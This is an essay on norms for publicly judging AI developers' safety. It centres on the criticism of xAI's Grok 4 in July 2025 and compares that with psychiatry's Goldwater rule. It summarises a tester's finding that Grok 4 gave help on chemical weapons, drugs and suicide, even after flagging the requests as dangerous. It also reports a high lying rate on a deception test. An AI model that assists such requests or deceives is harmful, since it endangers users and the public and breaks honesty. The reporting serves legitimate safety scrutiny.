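# Professional norms on publicly judging named AI developers' safety

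## What a public safety assessment is and what restrains it

A public safety assessment is a published judgement on how safe a named AI developer's models, practices or plans are. A developer here is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Elon Musk's xAI. Some assessments make only a specific finding, such as that a company released a model without a safety report. Others judge the company as a whole ("not a safe company") and count as overall verdicts.

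Some people think AI researchers should not publicly judge whether a particular developer is safe. A restraint norm is a shared expectation that researchers should withhold from the public some or all of their safety assessments of named developers. Nobody seems to have written such a norm into the rules of an AI or computing profession, but researchers do hold back, for reasons ranging from a signed contract to discomfort at criticising a competitor.

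### Who judges developers

A developer's own staff know the most about it but often say little. When the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote a letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He referred to the company only vaguely (CNN, 2026) and did not explain why he was leaving, so readers learned nothing about Anthropic that they could check. Anthropic thanked him for his research and noted that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards.

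Staff at rival developers have the expertise to assess a safety report, but they also stand to gain if the developer it covers looks bad. University researchers mostly work with models already on the market. Some have a commercial tie to a developer, which can be a salary, shareholding, grant, contract, free access or job prospect.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety practices. One of them is the nonprofit METR, whose *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what developers' written policies have in common. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models, often by agreement with the company.

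Campaign groups come closest to giving overall verdicts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) scores named companies and advises each on how to raise its score. Such scores quickly go out of date. The Institute finished scoring in early July 2025, so xAI's score did not cover Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July and which set off the dispute described below.

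People move between these groups or belong to two at once. Boaz Barak, who criticised xAI that month as an OpenAI researcher, was on leave from a post at Harvard. Dan Hendrycks, who responded on xAI's behalf, directs a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, and advises the company. Some of the most detailed criticism of xAI came from bloggers and anonymous testers who belong to no institution.

### Four objects of judgement

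Someone who calls a company unsafe may be judging its model's test results, its working practices, its honesty, or the consequences of its plans. Evidence that settles one of these can leave the others unresolved.

A public safety assessment can report test results. On 10 and 11 July 2025 an anonymous tester asked Grok 4 for help with chemical weapons, drug synthesis, extremist propaganda and suicide methods, among other things, and published the results as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*. The tester used no elaborate tricks. In several cases the model answered even though its summarised reasoning had marked the request as dangerous or illegal. Any subscriber could have repeated the test, which makes it decent evidence of what the product did on those two days. The tester did not try malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons, so the post supports no conclusion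 about those.

The tester also inferred that xAI had done little meaningful red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model before release to find its faults. The model's bad answers cannot establish this, because xAI may have skipped the tests, run them and released the model anyway, or relied on filters that failed. One commenter on the post gave some support for the last possibility, writing that xAI had intended classifiers (automatic filters) to catch such requests but that they worked poorly.

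A few days earlier, a previous version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and that incident was similarly ambiguous. *AI #125*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, reprinted a comment by the writer Sarah Constantin, who offered two explanations: xAI had not been careful enough, or nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will never behave like this. Both could be true, she added, and the first calls for public pressure on xAI and the second for more research. xAI's own account, which Willison (2025) reproduced, traced the behaviour to particular lines in the bot's instructions, including one that told it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". If that account, which comes from the company being judged, is right, the episode is mostly evidence of carelessness with one product.

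Judgements about a company's safety practices are limited because outsiders see mainly what the company chooses to publish. Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI after a year there, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Zvi replied that he could not judge the company on work he could not see. Missing documents are good evidence that a company is not open about its testing, but weaker evidence that it does no testing.

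To judge honesty, an assessor needs a claim or promise by the company and a record of what it then did. Later in 2025 xAI published a risk policy under which it would release a model only if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to think false. A week later it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose safety report gave a rate of 71.9 percent. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that xAI never directly acknowledged the breach. This is enough to say that xAI exceeded its own limit and did not own up to it, but not that it intended to deceive. xAI published the figure itself and gave reasons for thinking the risk low, namely that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that people would use it mainly for coding. The figure also does not show that the model was dangerous. The same critique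 says MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning the case where a powerful model pursues aims that its makers never intended.

Forecasts are the hardest assessments to support. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes two arguments a developer can make that a model is safe: the model lacks dangerous abilities, or it has them but safeguards prevent their misuse. By mid-2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their strongest models might give real help to extremists seeking biological weapons, so their case for safety depended on the safeguards. An outsider can test today's safeguards, but a forecast concerns models that do not exist yet and promises that have not yet taken effect. Under the policies that METR compared, a developer promises to add security and deployment measures as its models approach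 set thresholds of ability. A forecaster has to guess whether the people running the company will keep that promise under commercial pressure.

Commenters on the anonymous tester's post disagreed about what Grok's failure to refuse ugly requests shows about xAI's safety. One held that such refusals have almost nothing to do with the risk of human extinction, which depends on how capable the models become, and that the tester had confused danger to humanity with danger to a brand. Another answered that the failure showed negligence inside xAI compared with its rivals. A third agreed, adding that xAI had itself named its safeguards as the thing that prevents misuse, so if they do not work, the company has failed at a basic task it set itself. The main question is whether a developer's conduct on small risks predicts its conduct on large ones. Barak thinks it does, and wrote that the two kinds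 of safety work exercise "the same muscles". That is a reasonable guess, but neither side offered data.

### Five sources of restraint

A researcher who has formed a view about a developer may keep it private for quite different reasons.

The law is the most general restraint. A company can sue over a false statement of fact that damages its reputation, though courts in the United States and England protect opinion more. For example, "xAI published no safety report" is a statement of fact and has to be true, while calling the company "reckless" is closer to opinion.

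Contracts can restrict more speech, because they can also cover true statements. A non-disparagement clause forbids someone to criticise a company. Evaluators may instead accept publication review, which gives the developer a right to see, delay or cut a report before it appears. A company's policies may also require current staff to get approval for public statements, and the company can discipline or dismiss those who don't.

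A professional code is a written statement of conduct that a profession adopts for its members. In principle, the profession can admonish or expel a member who breaches it. A code is unenforced if breaching it brings no formal penalty in practice.

There are also informal norms, which are unwritten and have no tribunal to enforce them. They work through disapproval or the expectation of it. Norm erosion is a lasting fall in compliance with these norms or in disapproval of breaches.

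Outsiders will find it hard to tell these sources of restraint apart. Sharma's vagueness about Anthropic could have come from a contract, company policy, loyalty to former colleagues or a wish to write about something larger than one employer. An observer therefore learns very little about the strength of any norm by counting silent researchers. Cases where someone speaks and explains their earlier reluctance are more useful, but rare.

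### What the computing codes contain

Many AI researchers fall under the codes of conduct of two large societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the engineers' association IEEE. None of the ACM or IEEE codes discussed here contains a rule against publicly judging a named company.

The nearest clause is in the code of ethics that IEEE (2020) adopted, under which members undertake to avoid "injuring others, their property, reputation, or employment by false or malicious actions". The clause also covers rumours and verbal abuse. The companion code of conduct from IEEE (2014) rules out malicious rumours and defamation against a member, an employee or any "other person", on the internet or elsewhere. It is unclear whether a corporation counts as one of the "others" whose reputation members must not injure. Even if it does, an accurate criticism made in good faith does not breach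 the clause, which covers only false or malicious actions. A true statement made out of malice could breach it, however, and people suspect malice when the critic works for a competitor.

Other parts of the same code support speaking out. In the text that IEEE circulates through its societies, members commit to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". IEEE's *Code of Ethics* (1990) already included a promise to "seek, accept, and offer honest criticism of technical work".

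The current ACM code (2018) comes closer to a duty to assess. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*, a summary for the Linux community, quotes its statement that computing professionals have "a special responsibility to provide objective, credible evaluations" to the public as well as to employers and clients. The clause seems to call for careful assessments of developers, though a careless one might not be "objective" or "credible". ACM also says the code "serves as a basis for remediation when violations occur", so it is at least nominally tied to consequences.

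An earlier ACM code had some of the caution that supporters of restraint want. It required computing professionals to report signs of danger in the systems they work on, by blowing the whistle if necessary, but warned that "capricious or misguided reporting" could itself do harm. ACM told members to assess an incident thoroughly before reporting it and suggested that they consult other professionals. The passage is about reporting dangers and violations at one's own workplace. If applied to outsiders, it would require them to take care before speaking but would not require them to stay silent.

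The UK is planning a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance, which involves checking AI systems and vouching for them to others. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025 by DSIT, the British government's technology department, included a plan for a consortium that would write the code in its first year. BCS, the British professional body for computing, chairs the consortium. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* adds a skills framework and a study of the information that assurance providers need from the companies they examine, while BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* pairs the code with a registration process. *One year on*, a progress note from techUK, the industry association involved, described work on the code as "underway". Because the code is still being written, it does not yet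 restrain anyone. If the final text contains a rule on naming developers, it will apply only to assurance practitioners who choose to sign up, which leaves out most academics, campaigners and developers' own staff.

### Five versions of the norm

No code spells out what restraint means, so people who favour it can mean quite different things. Most of their views fit one of five versions, which differ in what they would allow.

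- The no-names rule: researchers discuss practices and results in general and identify no developer. This would end company scorecards, favourable ones included. It also works badly in a small industry, because "a leading developer released its best model with no safety report" pointed to one company in July 2025.
- The examination rule: nobody issues an overall verdict on a developer without having examined it from inside. Specific findings from outside remain acceptable. The model is a rule in American psychiatry against offering a professional opinion on public figures one has not examined.
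- The competitor rule: people who work for one developer do not comment on the safety of another. Academics and campaigners remain free to speak.
- The findings-only rule: researchers may name the company and report what they observed, and they leave out the verdict. "The company published no test results" is allowed and "the company is reckless" is not, however much access the speaker has had.
- The notice rule: researchers may name and judge a developer once they have told it what they intend to publish and given it time to answer.

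A researcher who follows the no-names rule can hardly break the other four, but those four cannot be ranked from strictest to loosest. The competitor rule depends on who is speaking and the notice rule on when, so a rival's employee could give a month's warning, publish only measurements, and still break the competitor rule. Under the examination rule, an outsider may call a single release reckless, which the findings-only rule would forbid.

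The examination rule also needs a definition of what counts as examining a developer, which nobody has supplied. A psychiatric examination is a familiar procedure with a beginning and an end, but examining a developer from the inside might mean a week with an unreleased model or months with internal records and staff. Someone who had spent only a week with the model would know a good deal about it but not much about the company's honesty or plans.

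### The criticism of xAI in July 2025

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its abilities, limits and dangers. xAI released Grok 4 without one. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) compares this with the company's promises. xAI had not publicly joined the commitments that several developers made at the White House in July 2023, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and being transparent about its risk assessments. Google and OpenAI also drew criticism in 2025 for releasing models before their system cards were ready.

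Barak posted his criticism in mid-July. He began, "I didn't want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor", and then called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Anyone could check most of the reasons he gave in the text that Zvi reprinted. He wrote that xAI had issued no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities, while every other leading developer published at least a card with some evaluations. He also wrote that the model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode", which offers users an animated partner to talk to, amplified existing problems of emotional dependence. He could not check whether xAI had done any safety training, and said only that it was unclear. He praised xAI's scientists and engineers and said that he did not want Grok to fail.

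Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's launch without documentation "reckless" and a break with industry practice. He conceded that OpenAI and Google had problems of their own, but said, "They at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings," and added, "xAI does not" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*).

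xAI's side came mainly from Hendrycks. He said it was "false" that the company had done no dangerous capability evaluations: it had run them. He gave no results, and xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed or would appear. On Grok's behaviour the company was more forthcoming. It apologised for the antisemitic posts, and after similar trouble with Grok 4 it changed the model's instructions and published the details.

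How far Hendrycks's reply undermines the critics depends on what each had claimed. Hendrycks said that tests took place but gave no results, so he did not refute Barak's claim that there was no *information* about them. Marks's last three words are more open to challenge. He may have meant that xAI does not both assess safety and document the assessment, which was true of Grok 4 as far as the public record showed. Or he may have meant that xAI does nothing to assess safety, which he could not have known from outside. He probably meant the first, because elsewhere in his posts he wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

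Set against the five versions, the two statements come out as follows.

| Version | Barak (OpenAI) | Marks (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| No-names rule | Broke it | Broke it |
| Examination rule | Borderline: a broad verdict on how xAI handled safety, from outside | Mostly kept it: "reckless" described one launch |
| Competitor rule | Broke it, and said he had hesitated | Broke it |
| Findings-only rule | Broke it with "completely irresponsible" | Broke it with "reckless" |
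| Notice rule | No prior notice reported | No prior notice reported |

The entries for the examination rule are the debatable ones. Neither man wrote that xAI as a whole was unsafe. Barak came closer, because "the way safety was handled" covers training, testing, disclosure and product design. A strict reader would say he needed inside access to xAI before writing that, while a lenient one would say he was judging a single product on its public record, which requires no such access.

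Both men could have followed the findings-only rule and lost little information. Without the adjectives, Barak's thread would still list the missing card, the harmful answers and the contrast with other developers. It would lose his opinion of how serious these problems were, which may have been the useful part for many readers, since a layperson can't easily tell whether a missing document is a trivial problem or a grave one.

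The anonymous tester's post also broke the no-names rule and the findings-only rule, because it named xAI and its title said that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails. The tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff on 16 July, but reported the conversation in an update to a post that was already public. By then xAI had added some simple keyword filters, which the tester said stopped none of the methods in the post.

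Hendrycks's reply, by contrast, breaks only the no-names rule. He was not a competitor, he had an inside connection, he stated a finding rather than a verdict, and the company hardly needed notice from its own adviser. Yet his claim was the hardest for outsiders to check. Four of the five versions would therefore have allowed his reassurance while removing or delaying at least some of the criticism.

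Barak's opening sentence is some evidence that a norm of restraint exists. He felt that working for a competitor was a reason to stay quiet, expected readers to see it the same way, and answered the suspicion of malice before anyone had raised it ("it's not about competition"). That he posted anyway suggests the norm is informal, not contractual. Zvi mentions a TechCrunch article that treated the open criticism from rival researchers as extraordinary, which is consistent with such a norm. He also records abuse aimed at Barak in reply, but his example, about the rot of Western civilisation, is unrelated to where Barak works. Barak's hesitation and the TechCrunch article are weak evidence for a norm across a whole field, and neither shows how many others considered posting and decided against it.

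xAI did later publish a risk policy and its first model card, as AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* records with no great enthusiasm. Whether the criticism in July had any part in that is unknown, since the company had already promised disclosure in Seoul more than a year before.

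## The Goldwater rule in psychiatry

The Goldwater rule is section 7.3 of the ethics code of the American Psychiatric Association (APA), the main professional body for psychiatrists in the United States. It bars members from giving a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined that person and have permission to speak. The APA adopted the rule in 1973, and it is the best-known case of a profession forbidding its members to judge named outsiders in public.

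### The poll and the lawsuit

The Goldwater rule is named after Barry Goldwater, an Arizona senator who won the Republican presidential nomination in July 1964. Ralph Ginzburg, publisher of the magazine *Fact*, and his managing editor, Warren Boroson, disliked the choice and decided to devote an issue to Goldwater's mind. Goldwater sued for libel, and the ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (1969), is the fullest record of how they produced the issue.

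The two men sent a questionnaire to 12,356 psychiatrists, asking whether Goldwater was "psychologically fit to serve as President of the United States". They reported that 2,417 replied. Of those, 1,189 said he was unfit, 657 said he was fit, and 571 said they did not know enough about him to answer. The New York Sun's *Ralph Ginzburg, 76, Magazine Publisher Who Tangled With Goldwater and Supreme Court* gives the resulting headline as "1,189 Psychiatrists Say Goldwater Is Unfit To Be President!" The 1,189 were about half of the psychiatrists who replied and a tenth of those asked.

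The covering letter was slanted. It told the psychiatrists that Goldwater had had two nervous breakdowns and invited them to explain his "public temper-tantrums". Ginzburg's only evidence for the breakdowns at that point was a pair of magazine articles based on an interview with Goldwater's wife, who later testified that by "nervous breakdown" she had meant being overtired. A survey from before the nomination had also found that psychiatrists favoured President Johnson over Goldwater by ten to one, and over other leading Republicans by even more. The appeal judges read the unedited replies and found that some were professional opinions and others were only political ones.

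Ginzburg then rewrote the replies, cutting remarks that favoured Goldwater, merging letters and adding sentences of his own, mostly without marking the changes. Of the 2,417 replies, 1,749 had no signature, yet he printed 31 anonymous letters as "name withheld", which implied that the doctors had signed them. He also printed one signed letter, which criticised the poll, as anonymous.

The APA had objected before the issue appeared. On 3 August 1964 its medical director, Walter Barton, wrote to *Fact* that a physician gives an opinion on someone's mental condition in confidence and after "a thorough clinical examination". He warned that the APA would disavow the results if the magazine published them. Ginzburg read the letter and published them anyway. The letter contains early versions of both requirements in the later rule, an examination and the patient's control over disclosure.

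Goldwater sued in September 1965. Because he had been a candidate for high office, he had to prove "actual malice", which in American libel law means that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The jury awarded him one dollar in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, $25,000 of it against Ginzburg and $50,000 against the magazine. The appeals court upheld the award, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) let it stand. Ginzburg had testified that he was proud of the issue and had already begun a similar poll about President Johnson.

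The case supports an examination rule less well than its fame suggests. Goldwater sued the publisher, the editor and the magazine, but none of the psychiatrists. The claim that he was paranoid came from Ginzburg, and no expert had reviewed it. Much of the evidence of malice concerned altered letters and selective quotation, which a duty to quote honestly would have covered. The psychiatrists had given opinions on a man they had never met, partly based on a false hint about breakdowns. This embarrassed their profession, but no court ruled on it.

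### The text and the 2017 opinion

At the time, the APA condemned using psychiatric commentary for political purposes, and nine years later it wrote the ban into its code. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) describes the APA's concern as protecting the public's view of psychiatry as a scientific and credible profession.

The Goldwater rule appears in Section 7.3 of the American Psychiatric Association's *The Principles of Medical Ethics With Annotations Especially Applicable to Psychiatry* (2013). It applies when someone asks a psychiatrist about a person who is in the public eye or has disclosed personal information through the media. The psychiatrist may share general expertise about psychiatric issues, but it is "unethical for a psychiatrist to offer a professional opinion" unless the psychiatrist "has conducted an examination and has been granted proper authorization for such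 a statement".

A psychiatrist must have both examined a person and received that person's permission before discussing their health. Even a psychiatrist who has treated a senator for years needs the senator's permission.

*Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* points to several ambiguities in other parts of the wording. The opening clause refers to psychiatrists who "are asked for an opinion". Read literally, this might leave psychiatrists free to volunteer one, which can hardly have been the intention. The section also doesn't define "professional opinion".

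In March 2017, two months after Donald Trump became president, the APA's ethics committee defined "professional opinion" broadly. Its chair, Ezra Griffith, said that a flurry of articles had suggested the APA's position was unclear. The definition covers comments on a public figure's behaviour and symptoms as well as a diagnosis, and it includes a statement that the person does *not* have a mental disorder. Members may therefore neither reassure nor warn the public about the mental health of a politician they have not examined. A similar rule for AI would stop researchers from vouching for a developer as well as from criticising it.

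The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*, published the same month, gives the committee's three reasons. First, psychiatric evaluation requires consent or some other authority, so commenting on a public figure without their consent breaches that principle. Second, judging someone without examining them departs from established methods and damages the integrity of both the psychiatrist and the profession. Third, such opinions can stigmatise people with mental illness.

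Several prominent psychiatrists accused the APA of expanding the rule while claiming to explain it. Charles Kels, a US Air Force lawyer, noted in MDedge that the language of section 7.3 had not changed since 1973 and that the critics were objecting to the committee's opinion. *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*, a defence of the rule in Psychiatric News, adds that the original text never mentioned diagnosis, so psychiatrists could not assume that avoiding one kept them within the rule. That is a fair reading of the text, but a member who had thought it acceptable to describe a politician's behaviour without naming an illness learned in 2017 that it was not.

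The opinion also has less formal authority than the rule. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Opinions of the Ethics Committee* (2025), the opinions are the committee's alone and "do not represent official positions" of the APA. A panel hearing a complaint would probably follow the committee's definition, but the rule it applied would be the 1973 sentence.

Allen Dyer, a psychiatrist who helped draft the rule, wrote in September 2020 that people had come to treat it as a "gagging order". He said the drafters had meant it as a principle and a matter of professional judgement, not an absolute prohibition. His remarks appear in a BMJ article that the psychiatrist Bandy Lee reproduces at length in *Mental Health Experts Warned against the Dangers but were Silenced*. Lee is the rule's best-known opponent, but the quotation is consistent with the code's foreword, which says that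 the annotations "are not designed as absolutes".

### Complaints and penalties

The rule binds only members of the American Psychiatric Association, not psychologists, neurologists or psychiatrists who have never joined. Psychiatrists can practise without joining because state boards issue medical licences. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association, a separate body for psychologists, has no similar explicit rule.

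Anyone with personal knowledge of the circumstances may file a written complaint against a member. The APA's 2013 procedures sent complaints to the member's local district branch, which could also open a case itself if it had reliable documents. The branch had to drop the case if the accused was not a member or the conduct was more than ten years old. It could settle a complaint by assigning the member a course or some reading, with no finding of guilt. Otherwise a panel of at least three people held a hearing, where the accused could bring a lawyer and question witnesses.

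A panel that found a violation could recommend one of three penalties.

- A reprimand, which stayed confidential even from other members.
- Suspension for up to five years. The member went on paying dues but could not vote or hold office.
- Expulsion, which needed a two-thirds vote of the APA's trustees.

When the APA suspended or expelled a member, it printed the member's name in its newspaper and told the licensing authority in every state where the member held a licence. It also told the National Practitioner Data Bank, a US register of actions against health professionals. The APA also printed the names of members who resigned while a complaint was pending.

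The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Procedures for Handling Grievances and Complaints of Unethical Conduct* (2023) has since replaced these arrangements. Complaints now go to the APA itself, which accepts them only about members in the United States and Canada who also belong to a district branch.

Nobody outside the APA seems to know how many members it has penalised under section 7.3, if any. No suspension or expulsion for breaking the rule appears to be on public record. Reprimands would not be made public, and the APA's published ethics opinions leave out real complaints. In the most relevant research, Michelle Hume, a forensic psychiatrist, and her colleagues collected data on complaints from the 72 district branches, after ethics committee members realised in 2019 that nobody had done so since 2007. But as Relias Media's *Study Shows Ethics Complaints in Psychiatry Could Be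 Declining* explains, they did not examine individual allegations, so their data cannot show how many complaints concerned public figures.

The APA has also moved away from punishment in general, and now puts more effort into teaching members its principles than into penalising breaches. *Ethics Committees Reimagined* describes committees that were once busy with complaints but now have time for new ethical questions, because most complainants go to state licensing boards. On the public evidence, the Goldwater rule looks close to unenforced. It has a tribunal and serious penalties on paper, and a quiet reprimand or two may have escaped notice, but there is no known case of the APA punishing a psychiatrist for speaking about a president.

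### Support and compliance

It is hard to tell how many psychiatrists support the rule. Bioethics Today's *A Professional Association's Complicity with Tyranny* cites an informal poll in which a large majority of psychiatrists wanted the APA to modify it, and adds that the APA had never run its own poll. The essay fiercely attacks the APA, and informal polls tend to attract people who already care about the question. "Modify" could mean anything from repeal to a narrow exception for heads of state. The poll justifies little more than asking the APA to conduct a proper one.

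Compliance is harder still to measure, because a psychiatrist who says nothing about a president may be obeying the rule, may fear an employer, or may have nothing to say. The numbers from 1964 provide a rough baseline. Before the rule existed, 1,846 psychiatrists were willing to tell the magazine *Fact* whether Goldwater was fit for office. The groups who have spoken against Trump by name are far smaller. In 2017, 27 psychiatrists and other mental health experts contributed to a book, and in 2026, 36 doctors signed a statement addressed to the Senate. The drop doesn't prove that the rule works, because signing such a statement takes much more courage than ticking a box on an anonymous form, and only 668 of the replies to *Fact* were signed.

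### The strain after 2016

During the 2016 election campaign, many psychiatrists voiced concern about Trump's state of mind. The APA's president, Maria Oquendo, warned members that breaking the Goldwater rule was "irresponsible, potentially stigmatizing, and definitely unethical". According to a critique from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she never justified this and only repeated the text of section 7.3. That is too harsh, since the APA published its three reasons in March 2017, while she was still president. The critique is more persuasive in questioning whether the rule belongs to medical ethics at all. A doctor who speculates on television about a stranger has no patient to harm, so the rule may be more about how professionals should behave in public.

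Some members left, including Leonard Glass, a psychoanalyst at Harvard Medical School, who resigned in April 2017 after 41 years in the APA. Glass's *Dealing With American Psychiatry's Gag Rule* distinguishes a "professional opinion" from the opinion of a professional. On this view, a psychiatrist who comments on the news is closer to an economist who comments on a budget than to a doctor who reports on a patient. The ethics committee's definition is too broad to allow that distinction, but it no longer applied to Glass once he had resigned. Resignations like his also make the remaining membership look more united than the profession is.

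Lee organised a conference at Yale in April 2017 at which psychiatrists discussed Trump's mental health and a "duty to warn" the public about it. She then edited *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump*, which had 27 contributors. In 2018 she argued that she had not broken the rule because she was assessing Trump's dangerousness, which she said was possible from a distance, rather than diagnosing him. The argument has some force if the rule bans only diagnosis, but much less if it bans professional opinions, because her claim to be heard on dangerousness rested on her training as a psychiatrist.

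Lee later lost her position at Yale and sued the university. A university can end a psychiatrist's appointment whether or not they belong to the APA, and for most people losing a job is worse than losing a membership.

In July 2017 a media report suggested that the American Psychoanalytic Association, a separate, smaller body, had told its members they were free to comment on public figures. Its president, Harriet Wolfe, said its ethics code covered clinical practice, not public commentary. She told Psychiatric News that if a member appeared to diagnose a public figure, it would be "unprofessional and alarming but not an ethical violation" (*Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent*, 2017). The two associations disapproved of much the same conduct, but only the American Psychiatric Association (APA) made it an offence. The APA reaffirmed its rule within days,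 and Rebecca Brendel, a consultant to its ethics committee, acknowledged that the rule did not apply to other groups. *APA's Goldwater Rule Remains a Guiding Principle for Physician Members* (2017) restated the rule in October.

Before the 2024 election, critics argued that the rule harmed national security by stopping psychiatrists from warning voters about a dangerous candidate. The duty to warn they had in mind comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case whose central line is "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." That case concerned a therapist's own patient and a threat to a particular person, and it limited a doctor's duty of confidentiality. Psychiatrists who have never met a politician have no confidences to break, so the case does not obviously give them a duty to speak.

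The largest recent challenge came in 2026. On 30 April, two senators' offices entered into the Congressional Record a statement by 36 doctors that called Trump mentally unfit for office and urged steps to remove him. *Medical Experts Declare President Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (Lee, 2026) reproduces the press release, which stresses that the signatories offered no diagnoses. Yet the statement, as quoted in Lee's *Statement of Presidential Medical Concerns to the U.S. Senate*, introduces its conclusions with "It is our professional opinion". That plainly breaches section 7.3, at least for any signatories who belong to the APA. Not all the signatories are psychiatrists, and Lee does not say how many are APA members.

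On 20 May, twenty psychiatrists and other clinicians wrote to the White House physician, asking him to obtain a full neuropsychiatric examination of the president and to brief Congress on the findings (letter printed in Lee 2026, *Twenty Prominent Psychological Doctors Write to White House Physician*). *Tarasoff* fits better here, because the White House physician does have a patient. The writers also concede something to the rule's defenders by asking for an examination, which they would have needed less if observation from a distance had settled everything.

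The rule remains in force. In 2026 the American Psychiatric Association still lists the 2013 edition as its code, and IBTimes UK's *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (2026), published on 5 October, describes the ban as current. Critics complain that the rule does not achieve its purpose. KevinMD's *The Goldwater Rule and the cost of psychiatric silence* (2026) argues that when psychiatrists stay silent, partisan commentators do the diagnosing. People do form views without expert help. In a Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos poll reported in spring 2026, 59 percent of Americans said Trump lacked the mental sharpness to lead. The APA could reply that it promised only to keep psychiatry's name out of such commentary.

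### What an examination adds

Much of the argument is about whether psychiatrists learn enough from examining someone to justify staying silent when they haven't. The APA says that an established assessment combines a careful study of medical history with a first-hand examination, which also allows the psychiatrist to rule out physical causes of odd behaviour. Section 7.4 of its code, the annotation that follows the Goldwater rule, also requires psychiatrists to examine a person themselves before certifying that person for involuntary treatment.

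The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam have questioned whether an interview gives better results than public records. A politician has good reason to seem calm and sensible for an hour in a psychiatrist's office, whereas speeches, decisions and former colleagues' accounts may cover forty years and many kinds of stress. The signatories of the 2026 statement noted that governments consult them on the psychological profiles of world leaders, presumably without interviews, which suggests that governments find remote assessment useful.

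The APA held a session on the rule at its annual meeting in May 2017, where Paul Appelbaum, a former APA president, called it "a valuable component of the ethics of psychiatry", and Jerrold Post summed up the range of views by calling it "a masterpiece of contradictions". Both quotations come from Psychiatric News' *Session on Goldwater Rule Elicits Diverse Reactions From Participants* (2017).

A defender of the rule can argue that psychiatrists do better with both an interview and a good public record, and that in some cases the information missing from the record is decisive, without claiming that an interview is better than the record. For example, if a drug's side effects explain a politician's rambling speeches, a doctor with access to the patient might discover this even though decades of press coverage would not reveal it.

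The *Fact* poll was a crude test of remote judgement, and the psychiatrists did badly. Of those who gave a verdict, 64 percent called Goldwater unfit and 36 percent called him fit. Since the question was yes-or-no, many of them must have been wrong. Someone examining Goldwater in person could also have asked him about the supposed breakdowns. But the poll asked about fitness for office, which is partly a political question, in a loaded letter sent during an election campaign. It is good evidence against snap verdicts on request, but weaker evidence against a careful assessment by someone who has spent months with the record.

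Even if the psychologists are right, some form of the rule would survive. Better evidence for remote assessment would weaken the APA's claim that psychiatrists need an examination to judge well, but it would not affect the requirement of consent. An accurate diagnosis of an unwilling stranger also invades that person's privacy, arguably more than a mistaken one does.

### A person and a company

Applying the Goldwater rule to AI means replacing the patient with a company, and much of the rule's justification does not apply to companies. The clearest difference is privacy, since a psychiatric opinion exposes something intimate about a person. A developer has no medical history, although it may reasonably protect its trade secrets and security weaknesses, and its employees have private lives. The APA's concern about stigma also has no real counterpart, because calling a developer reckless does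 not shame a group of vulnerable people. The concern for professional integrity still applies, because the public may stop believing AI researchers' careful verdicts if they also issue careless ones.

The right to refuse permission gives a patient control over personal information, but it would give a developer a veto over its own safety assessment, which it would presumably use more often against critics than admirers. Section 7.3 requires permission even after an examination, so under an equivalent rule, a researcher who had spent months inside a developer with full access would still need its approval to publish. The examination rule described earlier requires only inside access and is therefore much milder than the psychiatric original.

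The public record on a developer is in some respects better than the one on a politician. Outsiders can test a released model, as the anonymous tester did with Grok 4, while a psychiatrist cannot test a politician from a distance. Such a test is a kind of examination, and it hardly depends on the company's consent. But an outsider who judges the company's internal decisions from press reports is in much the same position as a psychiatrist who answered *Fact*'s survey.

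A company, like a politician, can sue a critic for libel. In Goldwater's case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit treated a false accusation of mental illness as libellous in itself under New York law, so he did not have to prove financial loss. He did have to prove that the accusation was false, and he used Air Force documents, his health records and his doctor's testimony to do so. A large developer would probably count as a public figure and face a similar burden. It would then have to open its safety records to the critic's lawyers, which is a good reason not to sue. But it also has far more money than most critics, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to silence someone who would have won.

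The appeal judges wrote that knowledge of a candidate's mental stability was "not only relevant but indeed crucial", since a president controls weapons of mass destruction. The APA still adopted its rule four years later, so it evidently did not think that high stakes made remote opinions acceptable. Its position is easier to defend for a candidate than for an AI developer. Voters can watch a candidate for months and form their own impression of his temperament, as they do with people they meet. Most cannot judge a system card that way, so they would probably lose more from AI researchers' silence than they do from psychiatrists' silence.

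## Should researchers refrain? The arguments and the objections

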